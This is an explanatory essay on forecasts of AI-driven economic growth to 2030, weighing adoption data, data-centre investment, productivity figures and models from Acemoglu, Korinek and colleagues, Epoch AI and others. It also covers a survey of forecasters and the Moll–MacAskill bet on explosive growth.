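Automation does lasting damage in one model, *Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues, because people save too little. In the model, young people save from their wages, and old software competes with the people who write new software. When software lasts longer, programmers' wages eventually fall, the young save less, and the economy can no longer replace its buildings and machines. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started, while the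 capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With a higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have a long time to react.

In the slump, the people who receive the income save more than firms want to invest, while in the long decline they consume what the economy needed for new machines. A government that paid people to spend during a slump would have to stop once savings fell short of what firms wanted to invest, or it would slow the growth it was trying to restore.

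## US growth to 2030 in the data and the forecasts

By late 2026, US data showed neither a slump nor explosive growth. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), but at only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Over the year to the third quarter, nonfarm business output rose 2.6 percent, an ordinary rate.

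### Many firms use AI a little

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau then widened the question to AI in any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Bureau data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

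The share of health care businesses using AI rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent over the same months. This was faster than the average, even though regulation should slow adoption in health care. But a clinic that uses AI only to write appointment letters counts as a user.

About 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in autumn 2026, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). On October 19 the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its survey question to comply with an executive order, which may again make the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

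Use is also shallow. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, far more than in the Census data, perhaps because executives count occasional use that a Census respondent would leave out. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

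Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI had a part in about 1.4 percent of the work Americans did in mid-2026. From records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, they estimate that the tasks AI affects make up 14 percent of all work, and from the Census data they assume that people use AI for a tenth of the cases that come up. The 14 percent is a cautious figure because it counts assistance at half weight and ignores tasks for which few people use Claude.

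### A building boom short of chips and power

AI has so far affected GDP mostly through the construction of data centres. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports the government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, in which investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. All business investment grew at 12.7 percent, its fastest rate since 2020. Business investment is roughly 14 percent of GDP, so it contributed about 1.8 points of the 3.4 percent growth in that estimate. The net contribution was smaller because firms imported many of the chips.

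Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent. Rainey says data centres squeezed it out, whereas Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, points to high mortgage rates. Both could be true, since heavy borrowing for data centres helps keep interest rates up. Home building is about 4 percent of GDP, so its decline directly took little more than a tenth of a point off GDP growth.

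Chips and power are already scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists of evidence up to about June 2026, finds that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs had risen because demand exceeded production capacity. Software prices had also risen, perhaps partly because of added AI features, and together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

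Electricity supply is under the same strain. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, the highest PJM's rules allowed. Data centres were the main cause, although PJM had also become stricter about how much power it assumes each plant can supply at peak. Higher prices reward companies that add power stations or chip factories, but both take years to build.

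### Jobs and productivity

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, Tabarrok notes, 2.3 percent reported more jobs, 2.0 percent fewer and 95.7 percent no change. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

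Young workers may be an exception. A study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, summarized in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else, such as a general slowdown in hiring graduates, may explain part of the fall.

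Productivity growth has sped up, but probably not mainly because of AI. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It is now about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old pace. Carollo and colleagues think the improvement mostly predates generative AI, and Korinek and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this. If AI makes people 35 to 57 percent more productive at 1.4 percent of their work, it has raised output per hour by around half a percent, or about a tenth of the 5 percent gain.

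Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation lowers that share, but the decline began in about 2000, so AI can at most have added to it.

### Why the record fits two explanations

Slow diffusion and lasting bottleneck tasks would both keep AI's effect on the national figures close to zero at present. If the limit is slow diffusion, the gains will be large once firms reorganize around AI, but if it is lasting bottleneck tasks, the gains will stay small even after every firm has reorganized.

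Suppose AI did its 1.4 percent of the work infinitely well. Labour earns about 60 percent of income, so that work accounts for 0.84 percent of GDP. The earlier formula for infinitely good machines gives an output gain of 0.36 percent if sigma (the elasticity of substitution between tasks) is 0.3, and 0.85 percent if it is 0.5. Spread over two years, the difference between the severe bottleneck and the milder one would be a quarter of a point of growth a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its figures by more than that. Its first estimate of the latest year's productivity growth was 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which it raised to 2.4 percent a month later.

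Measurement problems make AI's effect on growth even harder to judge. GDP includes spending on a data centre during construction, whether or not anyone later uses it. But GDP may also understate AI's gains because investment in reorganization goes uncounted, as happened with computers.

Firms that already use AI heavily offer better evidence on whether diffusion or bottlenecks limit growth. Diffusion is the constraint if their output rises a lot while other firms lag, and bottlenecks are if even these firms gain little. Software is the only industry with much evidence of this kind, and its releases rose far less than its lines of code, which points to bottlenecks. Most other firms do not yet use AI enough to provide such evidence.

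### The first estimates

The best-known low forecast came from Daron Acemoglu in 2024. He took an estimate that language models could help with about 20 percent of the tasks in the economy and assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He expected total costs on those tasks to fall by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of 0.66 percent over a decade, or about 0.07 points a year.

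Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year that firms would find AI worth adopting for far more tasks. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year and expected it to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

Both estimates are based on what GPT-4 could do, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI had already raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, though their figures rely partly on assumptions about the gain per task. If they are about right, AI delivered between a third and a little over half of Acemoglu's ten-year gain in about two years, while it was involved in only 1.4 percent of the work. That pace, 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, was still well below Aghion and Bunel's range.

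### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues extend the same arithmetic to 2030 in a model published by the Anthropic Institute. The gain in TFP is approximately

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those cases done with AI × gain on each case

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The gain on each case is a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 means a worker gets 57 percent more done. The table gives the inputs and results for all three scenarios. Results are relative to an economy without AI that grows by 2 percent a year.

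| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects in 2030 (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases done with AI (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (1.4% in mid-2026) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of it that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
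| TFP by 2030 | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP by 2030 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because automation also increases investment. When AI takes over a task, computers do the work instead of a person, so firms buy more computers. In the extreme scenario the economy ends up with 56 percent more capital, which adds more to GDP than the higher productivity does. Unemployment reduces the GDP gain. If office workers' pay could fall at once to whatever level kept them employed, GDP would be 36.6 percent higher instead of 32.4, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

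The result therefore depends on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the capital stock by 3 percent, and they also try other values.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
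| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| No limit | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

With scarce capital, GDP gains half as much as with unlimited capital, and the average worker loses. Korinek and colleagues chose a value of 3 because investors all over the world finance computing equipment and firms can build it in a year or two. The prices of memory chips and electricity suggest that 3 is too high for the next few years, at least for the equipment AI needs. If so, the second and third scenarios somewhat overstate growth to 2030, though even the lowest figure in the extreme column would be extraordinary.

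Adoption matters more. The model multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the share of cases in which people use it, so slow adoption can offset most of the gain from rapid progress. If AI reached the capabilities in the extreme scenario but people used it in only a tenth of the possible cases, TFP would rise by about 2.4 percent instead of 13.4 percent.

The Census figures are a rough guide to which adoption path is likely. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by about 8 points a year, it will slightly more than double by 2030. If it keeps growing by almost half each year, it will quadruple, and nearly every firm will use AI. If firms that use AI don't use it more intensively, the first path leads to roughly the modest rate of adoption and the second to roughly the substantial rate. The extreme scenario also requires typical users to rely on AI for much more of their work than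 they do now.

Besides better robots, the model leaves out other things that could raise or lower growth. It assumes that firms can sell everything they can make, so lost wages cannot cause a slump and the data-centre boom does not raise demand. Research speeds up only because a richer economy spends more on it. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030, and the model omits the feedback that could make growth explosive. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who commented on a draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest case was too low given the data, and more than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

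### Why Epoch AI came to expect faster growth

GATE, Epoch AI's simulation model, starts from capabilities instead. The economy invests in chips and AI development, AI learns to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. Simulated growth passed 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it could do 50 to 70 percent. Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who described the model's lessons in 2025, had expected bottleneck tasks to hold growth back until AI could do nearly everything.

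They then tried to slow growth in the model by adding investors who doubt that AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, AI companies that capture only part of the value they create, and workers who never move to another task when AI takes over theirs. With all three, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. Because no friction they tried kept growth ordinary, they came to expect explosive growth in a wider range of cases. They still advise against confidence in either direction.

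Sigma is about 0.61 in GATE and 0.5 in the model of Korinek and colleagues, and the two models predict similar growth at the same level of automation. When AI does about 30 percent of the work, growth is above 20 percent in GATE and about 15 percent in the other model. The models differ mostly in when AI reaches that share. GATE treats a task as automated as soon as AI can do it, ignoring the time firms need to adopt AI.

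That makes its dates unreliable. In its standard run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion. Citadel Securities reported AI investment of $650 billion for 2026, less than 3 percent of that. Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little. It is at least as likely that investors see obstacles that the model leaves out, such as power stations that take years to build and customers who use AI for an hour and a half a week.

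Wachter and Wachter model AI as a series of sudden increases in output and use stock-market valuations to set the long-run chance of further increases. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and long-run growth averages about 7 percent a year, with a lot of risk. They chose the scenarios to match industry forecasts, so the top of the range does not independently support those forecasts.

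### What economists and AI staff expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes the most careful survey so far, run from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Everyone forecast GDP growth and other figures for 2030 and 2050. They then estimated the chances that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, and made the same forecasts for each case.

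In the survey's rapid case, AI outperforms people at most cognitive work, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do, and the survey included a reminder that firms might be slow to use it. On average, economists gave the rapid case a 14 percent chance and gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61 percent chance.

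Every group, including AI company staff, had a median forecast of 2.5 percent growth a year. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. The economists cited slow diffusion, work that still needs people, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and the risk of war as limits on growth.

Karger and colleagues used the separate forecasts to show that respondents' overall growth forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about how fast the economy would grow under each kind of AI progress, rather than how likely each kind was. For example, an economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent, but still expected it to bring 3.5 percent growth, would raise their overall forecast by only about 0.4 percentage points. Keeping the chance at 14 percent but expecting rapid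 progress to bring 15 percent growth would raise it by 1.6 points.

The economists' forecast for rapid progress is hard to defend. Growth of 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5 would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050. If sigma is 0.5 and displaced workers move to other tasks, perfect AI would produce that gain by taking over only about a tenth of all tasks. In the rapid case, machines could do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as people by 2030, and firms would have 20 years to adopt them. War, social collapse or people giving up work could still keep growth low, and some economists did cite such outcomes. For slow adoption alone to keep growth that low, AI would have to spread about as slowly as electric motors did, even though in this case it could do most of the work of adoption itself.

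People may also forecast growth close to past rates because they find growth rates hard to reason about. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 simpler questions, such as which of eight tasks AI will be able to do by 2030 and how much time it will save. When they put each person's answers into their model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2030, about twice the public's direct forecast in the other survey. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

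The next table sets the forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | Bottleneck tasks | Adoption | Demand | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI improves 5% of tasks and leaves the rest as they were | Ten years | Everything finds a buyer | AI adds 0.07 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues | Sigma 0.5, and physical work stays with people | 4, 12 or 30% of work by 2030 | Everything finds a buyer | 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4% in 2030 |
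| Epoch AI's GATE | Sigma 0.61, until AI can do every task | No delay | Everything finds a buyer | Above 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks |
| Economists in the survey | Human work holds some industries back | Decades | Ageing and conflict reduce growth | 2.5%, or 3.5% by 2050 after rapid progress |
| Moll and Imas | Many jobs are too messy to automate | Long and unpredictable delays | Spending moves elsewhere and may be weak | 4 to 5% over 10 to 15 years |

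### Five conditions and a bet

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They show that an ordinary textbook model can produce a growth explosion, but they argue that such models quietly assume five things, all of which must hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on messy jobs, goods they value because a person provides them, or scarce physical inputs.
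3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The five conditions are not independent, because AI that could automate research would also be much better at automating everything else. A list like this can therefore make the outcome look less likely than it is. If each condition had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time.

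Double-digit growth for a few years does not need all five either. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent although research barely speeds up and people keep all the physical work, which becomes more expensive. The scenario does require fast automation of office work and firms willing to invest. Growth at that rate could not last, however. If AI without better robots can raise output to between 1.5 and 3 times today's level, growth of 15 percent a year would use up the whole gain in three to eight years. Moll and Imas therefore have good grounds for calling double-digit growth "extremely unlikely" as an average over 15 years, unless robots improve quickly, but the phrase is too strong for a burst of several years.

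Some AI insiders expect growth far above Amodei's 10 to 15 percent. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who advises people to plan for the economy doubling in a year during the 2030s. Ten years of doubling would make the economy about a thousand times larger. Moll and Imas suspect that insiders generalize from the rapid change around them. These forecasters seem unusual even among insiders, since the median AI company employee in the survey expected 2.5 percent.

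In August 2026 Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill made a bet on the disagreement, which others joined. MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), growth is measured from the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession does not qualify, and only humans count as people.

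At odds of 4 to 1, the bet breaks even if fast growth has a 20 percent chance. Readers cannot infer either side's beliefs from the odds, because a dollar would be worth less to people who won by betting on fast growth, in an economy that had just grown by 15 percent in a year. Someone who bets on fast growth for personal gain should therefore think its chance is above 20 percent. MacAskill's reasons are different, since his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other risks to humanity's survival.

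In the extreme scenario, the fast-growth side would narrowly win the bet. But if growth peaked at 12 percent in 2032, Moll would win even though the double-digit growth he thinks very unlikely had occurred.
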